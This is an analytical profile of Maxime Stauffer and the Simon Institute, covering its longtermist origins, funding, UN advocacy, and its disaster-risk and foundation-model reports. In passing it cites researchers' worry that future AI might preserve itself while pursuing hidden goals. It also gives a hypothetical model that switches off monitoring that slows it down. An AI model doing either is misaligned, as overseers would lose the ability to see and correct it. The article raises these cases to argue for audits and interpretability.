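# Maxime Stauffer and the Simon Institute on governing AI through the United Nations

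## Who Maxime Stauffer is and what the Simon Institute does

Maxime Stauffer is a policy researcher who co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021 with Konrad Seifert. The two still run it as co-chief executives. The institute is a think tank of about ten people that works on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It trains diplomats and international civil servants, brings them together with researchers, and advises states on the AI bodies they are setting up at the United Nations. It has no vote there, so any influence it has comes through the people it briefs.

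### Career before the institute

In their founding announcement, *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) wrote that they met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they started Effective Altruism Geneva, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Seifert dropped out of university in 2016 to build up the group. Stauffer continued studying, and a profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, lists international relations at the University of Geneva and computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University.

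Stauffer's jobs in those years mostly concerned how evidence reaches people in government. Stauffer did forecasting research at Geneva's Graduate Institute, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on evidence-based policymaking, and co-founded a research group called the Social Complexity Lab. The longest connection was with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer became a senior science-policy officer. According to a job advert from UNU-CPR, a research centre of the UN University, the University of Geneva founded the Interface in 2018 with support from the Swiss foreign ministry, to remove barriers between scientific institutions and international policy professionals. "Science-policy interface" is also the general term for the people, meetings and bodies that carry findings to policymakers and questions back to researchers.

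The Simon Institute grew out of more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers, and a working group at Effective Altruism Geneva that had spent three years on "understanding and improving policymaking". For the first year, Stauffer spent at most 60% of a working week on the institute and kept a university salary.

### The founding idea and its vocabulary

The founders called themselves longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Some philosophers hold a much stronger version. The Oxford-based Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* described longtermism as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are to influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. A diplomat can accept the Simon Institute's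 stated goal, that governments adequately account for future generations, without accepting this stronger version.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. UN usage can be looser. The UN's disaster-reduction office, UNDRR, commissioned a study from the institute called *Existential risk and rapid technological change*. On its page for the study, UNDRR describes an existential risk as "the worst-case scenario at a global scale", which would also include disasters that people survive and rebuild from.

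Stauffer and Seifert used these ideas to develop the rationale for the new organisation. They reasoned that civilisation can flourish over the long term only if it survives, so humanity must reduce catastrophic risks and build resilient systems. They considered policymaking the most influential deliberate means of doing so, but thought it needed improvement in four areas: the stories societies tell about the future, the institutions that might represent future people, the agendas that leave out rare but extreme risks, and the quality of decisions. The institute chose to work on decisions, on the theory that people who decide better will be able to bring about the other changes.

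That choice explains why the institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist, psychologist, economist and computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. His best-known idea is bounded rationality, which holds that people decide with limited time, attention and mental capacity, so they cannot compare every option and pick the best. If that is right, a delegate who already has too much to read gains little from one more report. According to an early description on EA Funds' donation page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, most think tanks supply information, whereas the institute meant to help policy networks process what they already had.

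The Simon Institute has since also presented its namesake as an AI pioneer who led academic exchanges between Western and Chinese researchers, in *Communications Lead*, a job advert from the winter of 2025–26. That background suits an organisation that now does AI diplomacy.

### What it does for diplomats and officials

In *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One* (2022), an unsigned account of its first twelve months, the Simon Institute reported 18 events, 14 publications and 504 attendees. It ran a two-day online workshop with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for about 30 people, half of them risk researchers and half officials who manage risk in international organisations. At another event, a dinner in November 2021 alongside a meeting of the states party to the Biological Weapons Convention, Oxford biosecurity researchers met senior delegates. The dinner cost $6,000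 to $7,000 including staff time, and the institute reported that a grantmaker in the field would have paid about $50,000 for it.

The institute developed a three-hour tabletop exercise in which participants manage a simulated pandemic, but then found that many diplomats could not spare the time and would have needed security clearance to take part.

The institute called its own estimates of how much of this would have happened anyway "at best, educated guesses". A commenter under the review said more bluntly that the institute's separate contribution was very hard to make out, since it had mostly worked through collaborations. The commenter later regretted the tone but did not think the substance exactly wrong. A go-between has this problem because it succeeds when other people act, and those people usually have their own reasons for acting.

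The later work looks similar in form but is about AI. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a 2025 profile on a Geneva site that tracks digital policy, lists a three-part briefing series on AI governance for missions in Geneva, courses for missions in New York in English and French, live demonstrations of AI systems, and workshops for negotiators working on the UN's new AI bodies. The institute also privately supports individual officials. It said in the communications advert that much of its work "happens behind closed doors", so outsiders can check only part of it.

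The Simon Institute deliberately chose to work quietly. In replies under the founding announcement, Seifert argued that insiders who work within policy networks do better than campaigners who appeal to the public. Seifert cited research, strongest for the United States, which found that an advocacy campaign's budget did not predict its success, while the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions did. The commenter MichaelA countered that marches and public campaigns had probably opened the way for action on climate change and civil rights. Seifert answered that public pressure creates "windows of implementation" in which politicians adopt whichever proposal looks best at that moment, so pressure helps only once good proposals exist. This argument is reasonable for a young organisation without finished proposals, but weaker as a general rule, because findings about American lobbying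 may not apply to the UN and because finished proposals can also go for years without anyone promoting them.

### From catastrophic risk to frontier AI

At first the Simon Institute treated AI as one risk among several. In the 2022 review it said it was working on the governance of risk in general, not on specific threats such as AI or engineered pathogens. It said this approach suited international debate better and kept the institute from looking partisan. Only its most ambitious budget, of about CHF 8 million, included teams for biosecurity and AI.

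According to Digital Watch, the institute narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023 because AI is among the most consequential technologies of our time. The founders had scheduled their board to judge that same year whether the institute had succeeded. The institute's public description of itself changed later. In March 2025, *Executive Assistant to the Co-CEOs*, another of its job adverts, still described its mission as helping multilateral bodies (those open to all or most states on formally equal terms) to think long-term and reduce global catastrophic risks. By the following winter, the institute described its field as frontier AI governance and international diplomacy.

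The institute's approach to advocacy also changed. In 2021 Stauffer and Seifert wrote that they had no plans to make policy recommendations or run advocacy campaigns in the foreseeable future. By 2024 the institute was responding to successive drafts of a UN agreement, and in 2025 it recommended designs for two UN bodies. Seifert had partly anticipated this change in the 2021 replies, saying that "highly targeted advocacy" was part of the plan and would be general at first, then probably more concrete once the institute had experience and standing.

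The institute has also taken up great-power diplomacy. Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a notice for a San Francisco gathering in around early 2025, said the institute's priority until September of that year was a UN scientific panel supported by both the United States and China. The institute was also exploring projects on US–China mediation. The notice praised its "neutral facilitation" but also argued that the West needed a two-part approach to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". Making both statements is awkward for a group that wants Chinese officials to trust it. The institute had recognised this risk in 2022, when it wrote that using different framings for different audiences might cause confusion.

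According to the newsletter item *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP*, the Simon Institute was recruiting four specialists in July 2026, one each for US AI policy, technical AI governance, AI and biosecurity, and AI and international security. Biological risk, a main theme of the institute's first year, has thus returned as part of its AI work.

### Money and staff

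The institute began poor. It took in about CHF 144,000 (some $156,000) in its first year, after six proposals to EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, for about $600,000 had brought in $46,000. By the Simon Institute's account the funders worried mainly about its short track record in policy work where mistakes could do harm. They paid for a minimal version, on condition that it seek no other grant above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. The Swiss government agreed to CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk governance, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, Stauffer's employer, to CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise. (These sums come to more than the year's total, presumably because some of the agreed money had yet to arrive.)

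Larger grants followed within months. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in July 2022, lists $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its team resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees never got the money they were promised, and others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting. The entry lists the $820,000 as received, but it predates the collapse by four months, so it doesn't show whether the institute got the full sum or kept it.

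The institute's largest grant on record is $1,461,194 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a major American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The grant was for general support, so the institute could spend it as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy listed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a grant data page, dates it to April 2024.

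In early 2022 Seifert was the only full-time worker, with Stauffer part-time and one contractor. A June 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* put the team at about ten and advertised an operations specialist role at CHF 104,017 to 137,200 a year. Ten salaries near that level would total roughly CHF 1 million, well above the Open Philanthropy grant of about $730,000 a year, so the institute very likely has other substantial backers. Most of its known large funders come from effective altruism or the AI-risk community around it. A delegate weighing the institute's advice would want to know this, although it doesn't make the advice wrong.

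### How an outsider can affect a UN text

Only states adopt UN agreements. For a text like the 2024 Global Digital Compact, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to lead the talks. The ambassadors invite written contributions and hold consultations, some open to companies, academics and campaign groups. Then they publish a first draft. States propose changes line by line, the ambassadors issue revised drafts, and near the end they usually circulate a text that counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. States then adopt the agreement by consensus or by vote.

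An outside group can send in ideas before the first draft exists, comment on each revision, and brief delegates, who may then propose a sentence as their own. A government or the two ambassadors must always take up the idea, and its origin is usually no longer visible once they do. A match between a think tank's submission and the final wording is therefore weak evidence of influence, since a dozen others may have asked for the same thing.

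Reports by the Secretary-General work differently, because UN staff write them and states do not negotiate the wording. Personal contacts can count for more. By the Simon Institute's account, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two existential-risk organisations used theirs to help bring the term "existential risk" into the first document on this list:

- **September 2021:** Secretary-General António Guterres published Our Common Agenda, a reform report that proposed a Summit of the Future.
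- **October 2023:** Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which reported that December and again in September 2024, when it called for a scientific panel and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.
- **September 2024:** At the Summit of the Future, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
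- **August 2025:** The General Assembly set the terms of both bodies, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- **July 2026:** The UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, with the Scientific Panel's first report to inform them, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts.

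## The case for protecting future generations through the UN

The founders chose the UN before any of its AI bodies existed, and AI played little part in their reasons. In their 2021 announcement, Stauffer and Seifert set out a theory of change, an account of how they expected their organisation's work to achieve its goal. It starts with the flourishing of civilisation and ends with training for officials.

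### From survival to better decisions

Few people would reject the first step, that a civilisation must survive catastrophes to flourish. Deciding how much people alive today should give up to reduce the risks is harder, and the founders offered no figure or rule for it.

They also called policymaking "the most influential form of explicit value-driven coordination". The comparison is plausible. A government can tax, fund and ban things to protect people born in 2100, while nobody steers a market towards a stated value like that, even though markets arguably coordinate more people than any ministry does. But policymaking may still not be strong enough to protect future generations, especially with AI, where a few companies decide what to build and officials have to work through them.

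The founders wanted to improve the public narratives, institutions, agendas and decisions involved in policymaking. Their aims were mostly broad. The most concrete was for agendas to cover extreme risks and how they interact, for example by including catastrophic risks other than climate change in the UN's post-2030 agenda. They also wanted decision-makers to rely on ethics and evidence, cope with uncertainty and urgency, and handle disagreement without groupthink.

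Stauffer and Seifert began with how officials make decisions, and had already researched what helps them do it. Stauffer compared four methods in a 2020 talk about that research, *How to guard the guardians themselves*. Multi-criteria decision analysis gives officials a formal procedure for setting priorities. Serious games let them experience the results of their choices in a simulation. Nudging changes small features of how a choice is presented. The fourth method is to make teams more diverse.

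The two researchers found 194 references and reviewed 111. They gave each method yes-or-no scores on whether it strengthened known drivers of good group decisions and whether it suited political conditions such as time pressure and slow feedback. Decision analysis and serious games scored much higher than the other methods. The nudging studies covered matters like passwords and food, and none dealt with political decisions. The work on diversity came mostly from companies. The high score for serious games helps explain why the institute put so much effort into its pandemic exercise, which is a serious game.

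Stauffer admitted that the underlying studies were mostly of low to mediocre quality, and that the review could not show whether decision analysis leads officials to help more people. This is a serious gap in the founders' argument, because officials who learn to make better decisions may just use that skill to win the next election. The founders partly addressed this by including ethics in their idea of a good decision, but the methods that scored well are procedures that can serve almost any goal.

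In his talk, Stauffer also gave a reason not to begin with institutions. People had proposed more than 60 mechanisms for representing future generations, including an ombudsman and different voting systems, and nobody knew which worked best.

### Why the UN, and why Geneva

The main argument for working internationally is economic. Stauffer and Seifert followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in treating the reduction of catastrophic risk as a global public good that spans generations. Everyone benefits from a public good whether or not they paid for it. If one country spends heavily to prevent pandemics, most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, so each country has a reason to spend too little. Some risks, such as nuclear war, also arise between countries, and no single government can remove them.

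The founders had practical reasons too. Other longtermist policy groups focused mainly on the United States and Britain, so few people worked at the international level. The founders thought security concerns hindered national work, while multilateral bodies offered neutral places to talk, including for two countries seeking a deal with each other. They also expected international law and norms to influence what governments do at home.

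Geneva hosts much of the UN and diplomatic missions from almost every country. By the founders' count, its policy events draw more people each year than the 300,000 who live there. Local foundations hold about $17 billion, money the founders considered almost impossible to access from elsewhere. Stauffer and Seifert had lived in Geneva since 2014 and had contacts there. They said they expected to support similar work in Brussels if the institute proved useful.

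Most of these reasons support international cooperation in general. The public-good argument shows that countries need to coordinate, but the ten countries that matter most for a given risk could do that through a treaty among themselves. The institute needed a further argument for working through the UN, which has 193 members.

### Institutional fit, with a worked example

Part of that argument uses the idea of *fit*, which has a longer history in environmental research. Researchers there ask, for instance, whether a river authority covers the whole river. In the 2021 working paper *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, Stauffer, Seifert and two colleagues applied the idea to the long-term future and named four dimensions on which institutions need to improve: spatial, temporal, functional and representational.

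If an engineered pandemic had a 0.5% chance of starting in any given year (an invented figure), the chance of one starting during a government's four-year term would be 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. Over fifty years, the chance would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. A prevention programme that took eight years to build and then halved the yearly risk would cut the fifty-year chance to about 13.5%. But the government that started it would pay half the construction costs and leave office before the risk fell.

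That is poor temporal fit, and four years is a realistic figure. John said in *Representing future generations*, a 2020 talk that the founders cited when they called for institutional reform, that political institutions generally work on timescales of two to four years. Longer terms of office might not help much, because citizens as well as politicians have horizons too short for long-term problems, according to Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*.

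This government also has problems on the other dimensions. The outbreak could begin in any country, but the government's programme covers only its own laboratories (spatial fit). Its health ministry understands disease, but other departments may control laboratory licences and trade in synthetic DNA, so no one office has both the knowledge and the powers (functional fit). Many of the people who would die in year 45 have not been born, so nobody in office answers to them (representational fit).

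The four dimensions are a useful checklist, and the case for the UN is clearest on geography, because nearly every state is a member. The UN does less to lengthen time horizons, since its delegates take instructions from the same four-year governments. Representing future generations is harder still. In Our Common Agenda, Guterres suggested that states turn the inactive Trusteeship Council into a forum that would deliberate on behalf of future generations, but such a forum could only advise.

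The Simon Institute reported in 2022 that the journal *Futures* had rejected the paper, but that practitioners and academics had responded well to it. The institute also said it was discussing the paper's practical implications with the Swiss government.

### Quiet work and its critics

Stauffer and Seifert saw policymaking as a long argument in which people gradually reach consensus, so they planned to work with small groups through personal contacts. Seifert's main evidence was lobbying research that linked success to an advocate's connections rather than a campaign's budget.

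This evidence doesn't really compare insiders with public campaigners. Inside lobbying costs money too, and a public campaign can have well-connected leaders. Well-connected advocates may also choose causes they expect to win. Stauffer was careful about this in 2020, basing his preference for insider strategies on "the small bits of evidence we have", and Seifert agreed that the conclusion could do with more scrutiny.

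Michael Aird, the commenter who raised the example of civil rights marches, leaned towards the founders' approach but thought they had left out the option of quietly making specific recommendations to a few key policymakers. An organisation could do this without a public campaign and without first spending years building capacity. Aird thought it might work especially well for technical policies that cost little and attract little attention. Seifert accepted the point and said that such advocacy was also a good way to build capacity, because an organisation learns who its allies are and can test ideas at low risk. The institute moved to specific recommendations within a few years.

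Aird also asked whether the problems might be too urgent for a slow approach, since an important opportunity could pass or somebody with worse ideas could set the direction of a new policy area first. Aird found it plausible that this justified rushing, but did not believe it did. Seifert replied that longtermists had no finished policy designs to push through, and that an alarmist newcomer would soon lose its credibility. Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later and wrote that "there's just no sustainable way in which a new actor can act urgently".

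Guterres published Our Common Agenda less than six months after the exchange, and the Simon Institute judged 17 of its 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. Organisations involved in carrying out the agenda made the first contact with the institute because of its workshops and publications, as Seifert's approach would predict. But Aird's worry was reasonable, because the opportunity came well before the institute was ready for it. The institute then had one full-time worker, and it told readers that it needed "surge capacity" to use the opportunity.

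Seifert and Aird never resolved their disagreement about the public. Seifert compared public attention to a carrot that "grows legs" and runs its own way, making it harder to change course after learning something new. Seifert added that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird answered that members of the European Parliament do have voters, and that UN delegates take instructions from governments, which voters influence. Seifert did not respond to this last point in the thread. It is a good point, because a delegate whom the institute has persuaded still needs permission from their government, and quiet briefings in Geneva can't do much if that government sees no domestic reason to care.

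### Does the UN matter enough?

In a 2022 review, the Simon Institute described the UN as "a source of symbolism with some agenda-setting and policy design power". It expected UN texts to influence national priorities, help the institute find allies, and perhaps lead to new treaties. In a footnote, it said it had not fully justified working with the UN and would do so in a separate post.

In a comment under that review, Nuño Sempere raised this gap and also questioned the institute's separate contribution. Sempere started out strongly expecting the UN to be "decidedly mediocre and not that relevant", but was unsure how far to defer to the institute's expertise. The United States and Russia had agreed on New START, which limits their nuclear weapons, outside any UN framework. The Biological Weapons Convention had a tiny budget, and the United States was reluctant to work through UN structures.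 Sempere had also once tried to work out how much the UN's Sustainable Development Goals changed American aid spending, and could not tell.

Sempere then challenged the institute's claim in the review that more effective international cooperation was essential because no single country could bring about safety from any of the key risks. Sempere suggested that if the United States, China and maybe Britain avoided something like an AI arms race, the world might already be in a decent position on AI policy. This doesn't contradict the institute's claim, since it still involves more than one country, but it does mean that needing cooperation doesn't imply needing the UN.

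A short reply on the institute's behalf called the criticisms very reasonable but said that a full response was "continuously not the best use of time". It added that the institute had secured about two years of funding and that Sempere might understandably remain undecided. A small organisation can fairly decide not to spend days on a forum comment, but the reply did not answer the main questions, which were whether and how a UN text changes what powerful states do, and why governing AI requires the other 190 governments.

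But Sempere's examples are weaker than they look. States set the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, so its size is as much evidence of how little they want to pay as of the UN's competence. New START covered two countries because those two hold most of the world's nuclear warheads. To stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, and the General Assembly then commended it to all other states in 1968. AI governance might follow the same pattern, with a few powers doing the hard bargaining and the UN spreading the result. That would give the UN a useful role, though a smaller one than the institute's language suggested. Stauffer has since made a fuller case for the UN over smaller groups of states.

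Sempere thought that funding the institute still made sense as a bet on a small chance of a large payoff. That seems about right for 2022, when the institute had shown that it could get access to UN discussions but not yet that those discussions mattered.

### Whose values, and in whose words

Some definitions of existential catastrophe would include a future in which humanity lived in peace for a million years but never developed advanced technology, because they measure the loss against the enormous value the future might have held. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that such definitions depend on utilitarianism (judging outcomes by total wellbeing), transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits) and longtermism. Most people do not hold these views, so a field that speaks for humanity as a whole is promoting the values of one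 group. Cremer and Kemp add that this suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks.

These critics worked in the field themselves. When Cremer and Kemp first posted the paper in December 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both centres had worked with the Simon Institute in its first year.

Some of the institute's language closely fits their description. In 2022 the Simon Institute saw a chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" deep inside international bodies that claim to represent everyone. It hoped to draw most of its money and staff from the "value-aligned" effective altruism community. An official from a country with no such community could fairly ask who chose these values.

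The objection does much less damage to the practical work, because governments have reason to prevent pandemics whatever they think about the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, without longtermism. They also argue that a prominent longtermist argument implies humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that a democratic government could not base its policy on this. If they are right, the institute could have made most of its proposals without relying on longtermism.

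The founders, Stauffer and Seifert, kept the institute's openly longtermist branding. They wrote that it would help establish a field, attract allies, and stop the institute from drifting into projects far from its values. They also thought concern for future generations was already respectable in policy circles. But they avoided effective altruism branding, partly because it might harm their reputation or politicise the work.

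Values matter more when risks compete for attention. Officials asked the Simon Institute why they should focus on unlikely events when so much already happening seemed dangerous. The institute took this as a sign that many of them understood risk distributions even less than it had thought, and in some cases that was probably right. But an official could understand the probabilities and still put this year's famine ahead of a small chance of catastrophe in 2070, and training in risk can't settle that disagreement.

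The institute also learned that talk of existential risk often put off optimistic officials, who wanted to focus purely on progress. Many officials thought of a good future as a sustainable life within the planet's limits, and found the proposed solutions too dependent on technological utopias. This objection, from the people the institute was trying to win over, is close to Cremer and Kemp's complaint.

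The Simon Institute adapted its framing to each UN body, because some talk in terms of security and others in terms of development, sustainability or human rights. Researchers found some of its framings not technical enough, while policy audiences found others too theoretical. Fearing that the varied framings would cause confusion, the institute planned at least two studies to test its messages. It also looked for examples that everyone already knew, such as COVID-19 and the nuclear danger around the war in Ukraine, to explain how things could easily be worse.

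Talking about AI has made some of this easier. Digital Watch describes the institute's current work as frontier AI diplomacy, which delegates can judge without having a view on future generations.

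## Extreme risk and foundation models in reports and advice to the UN

In 2015, UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework, a voluntary plan for reducing disaster risk by 2030. It covers both rare and frequent disasters, whether the hazards are natural or technological. When the UN reviewed progress halfway through, in 2022 and 2023, the Simon Institute used the review to raise the issue of existential risk.

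### A study for the disaster review

UNDRR, the UN's disaster-reduction office, published *Existential risk and rapid technological change* in 2023 as part of the review. The institute wrote the 61-page study, with Stauffer as first author. The study brought the topic of existential risk into UN material, but it did not commit any government because states did not negotiate the wording.

According to UNDRR's summary of the study, the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but this is no longer so. Technology now changes too fast for the people who manage its risks to keep up, and it can do great harm through accidents or misuse. The study focuses on biotechnology and AI. It concludes that a worst-case global disaster is increasingly likely, and that existential risk and technological hazards already fall within the Sendai Framework.

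The point about the framework mattered most for the UN. If it is right, disaster officials can work on extreme risks from AI under the existing agreement, without persuading 193 states to negotiate a new one. The claim that the danger is growing is harder to check. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no past data to show a trend, and the claim has to rest on expert judgement and on what the technologies can do.

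According to Digital Watch, the study explained the main risks of AI and possible ways to govern them. The institute's next report cited the study for the claim that AI is an existential risk in itself and also makes other dangers worse. It also cited the study for the remedy in the study's subtitle, risk-informed development, in which countries consider the risks that development creates as they plan it. For example, a government that wanted AI to run its power grid would work out beforehand how to keep hospitals open if the system failed.

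### Which hazards could become global catastrophes

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues then asked which known hazards could grow into such a disaster. The seven authors came from the Simon Institute, UNDRR, the International Science Council (a worldwide association of scientific organisations), Cambridge and University College London. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

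They defined a global catastrophic risk as an event that governments and companies together could not control. It could kill at least 10% of the world's population or change humanity's course, but people could recover from it. An existential risk could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This is stricter than UNDRR's phrase about a worst case at a global scale. It also avoids one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints, because a peaceful humanity that never developed advanced technology would not count as a catastrophe.

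The authors admitted that the 10% threshold was arbitrary and noted that other researchers had proposed 25%. They put COVID-19 deaths at 6–20 million and concluded that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. That is true only for the lower part of their range. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, which is 133 times 6 million but only 40 times 20 million.

UNDRR and the International Science Council had already catalogued 302 hazards. The authors surveyed specialists in each type, asking which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe and how, and used 254 of the responses. They dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses and looked at how far respondents agreed about the rest. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, an agreement rate of 49%.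 The authors selected the ten hazards with the highest rates:

- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols.
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- **Technological:** nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices.
- **Social:** international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict.

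Agreement among respondents is a poor measure of danger. More people thought that flash floods could escalate than thought so of armed conflict, but floods also drew more dissent. Under this rule, a hazard that five out of five people picked would rank above one that 40 out of 41 picked. A yes also did not show how likely or how deadly the respondent thought the disaster would be. Algal blooms made the list, although the authors describe their effects as dead fish, poisoned seafood and economic losses, far short of 800 million deaths. The list left out asteroid impacts, which the authors used as an example of an event that could directly cause human extinction. The authors did say that the list was incomplete and that they mainly wanted it as a basis for finding common features.

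AI was not in the catalogue, so respondents could not vote on it. Some named it and climate change as missing drivers of risk, and the authors added both. They thought AI could make wars, pandemics and cyberattacks worse, and that future systems might improve themselves or try to preserve themselves while pursuing goals that people could not see. The report therefore includes AI on the basis of respondents' suggestions and the existing literature, not the agreement test.

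The authors found ten features that such hazards tend to share. They grow exponentially, reach the whole world, damage one system after another, change societies irreversibly, overwhelm emergency services, and erode the trust that states need to respond together. They are also uncertain, require several governments to act, and often come from technology, including technology still in development.

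A virus designed with AI is a useful example, because the authors listed engineered pathogens among the hazards AI could create. The catalogue had no AI entry that covered it, but it would count as a deadly pandemic, a category that included engineered outbreaks. It also has most of the ten features. Each patient can infect several others, and air travel can spread the virus worldwide within weeks. Hospitals, ports and power stations lose staff to illness. Existing vaccines may not work, and governments may suspect one another of releasing the virus and share less information. Irreversible change is less certain, since societies have recovered from terrible pandemics.

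But almost all of these features belong to the virus. AI contributes by helping more people design such a virus, so some of the best safeguards might be checks on the AI model or on companies that sell synthetic DNA. A biased hiring system, by contrast, has few of these features. It could harm millions of people, but the harm would not multiply by itself or overwhelm emergency services.

The authors matched each feature to a weakness in how governments manage risk and to a past event. Their example of technology outpacing regulators was the 2011 controversy over H5N1 bird flu, when scientists and officials argued about how to oversee such research after two groups created strains that spread more easily among mammals. They wanted governments to focus on the hazards most able to escalate, even if others were more likely. They thought central parts of government should probably take charge,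 so that the work did not add to the burden on emergency agencies. They also wanted planners to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing.

They claimed that preparing for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to all disasters. This is true of general measures such as spare hospital beds and backup communications. It is less true of specialised ones, such as a plan for growing food without sunlight after a nuclear war, which won't help a town that floods.

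UNDRR and the International Science Council had also commissioned a background review for the hazards report. Sundaram and Mani, two of the report's authors, published it with newer material in May 2025 as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. The review treated existential risks as the most extreme kind of global catastrophic risk, whereas the 2023 definitions had separated the two because people could recover from a global catastrophe. It also cited work by ÓhÉigeartaigh, who judged that volcanoes, asteroids and space weather had low potential to end humanity, and was less certain about AI, biological agents, nuclear war and climate change. This assessment supports the institute's emphasis on dangers that people create, although volcanoes could still cause a global catastrophe.

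Sundaram and Mani's findings on who does the research are more awkward for the UN. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the English-language academic literature they found, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on these risks. Searching in English will exaggerate the gap, but an African delegate could still fairly ask who had drawn up the list of dangers the UN was adopting.

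### Why the institute chose foundation models

While the disaster work continued, the UN was collecting ideas for the Global Digital Compact, its planned agreement on digital cooperation. In 2023 the Simon Institute contributed a short paper, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*. AI governance had emerged as a priority in three workshops with academics, diplomats, companies, UN staff and campaign groups. The institute then read what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023, so that its own submission would add to theirs.

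The Simon Institute chose to focus on foundation models, which are large AI models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The institute wrote that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. More computing power brings unpredictable new capabilities, and engineers cannot reliably align a model with human values because they do not know how it reaches its conclusions. A few large corporations did most of the leading work, and no single country could easily regulate them.

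The institute listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as present risks, and added that experts worried larger models could undermine human control of critical infrastructure. It claimed that all of these problems arose because developers were not accountable enough and lacked interpretability tools, which show how a model works inside. If so, people worried about discrimination today could campaign for the same remedies as people worried about a future catastrophe.

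Interpretability tools and outside audits work well for faults that a developer neither intended nor noticed. Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to screen loan applications, and the model marks people down for living in certain districts. Or suppose a company lets a model run its computer network, and the model has learned to switch off monitoring that slows it down. In both cases nobody can see why the model acts as it does, and nobody independent checked it before release, so these measures could catch either fault.

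The claim fails for surveillance, even though surveillance was on the institute's own list. A government that uses AI to identify protesters from camera footage may understand its system well, and the system does what the government wants. Better interpretability would not help the protesters, and better control could hurt them by making the system more useful to the police. They need laws that limit what the government may do, and courts willing to enforce them. Holding developers accountable would help only a little when the government using the system is doing the harm.

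### The four recommendations and the adopted Compact

Schmidt noted in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (2024) that hundreds of contributors, from China and Microsoft to private individuals, sent in ideas. Any match between the institute's ideas and the Compact that states adopted in September 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the institute influenced it.

The institute first asked for more AI expertise. It proposed scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries to visit leading AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and wanted the proposed UN Futures Lab to hire people who forecast AI progress. The Compact has a similar aim. In it, states promised to set up a scientific panel and to help developing countries build AI skills through training and partnerships, but the training commitments are general.

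The institute wanted countries to coordinate independent AI auditors through something like the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear regulators use that forum to share their experience, and it is separate from the agency's inspections. The institute called audits a "win-win" because companies were eager to prove that they were trustworthy. That was optimistic, since an audit can also delay a launch or expose a fault. The Compact created no auditing forum, but in it states committed to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, and asked technology companies to develop accountability frameworks with auditable public reports.

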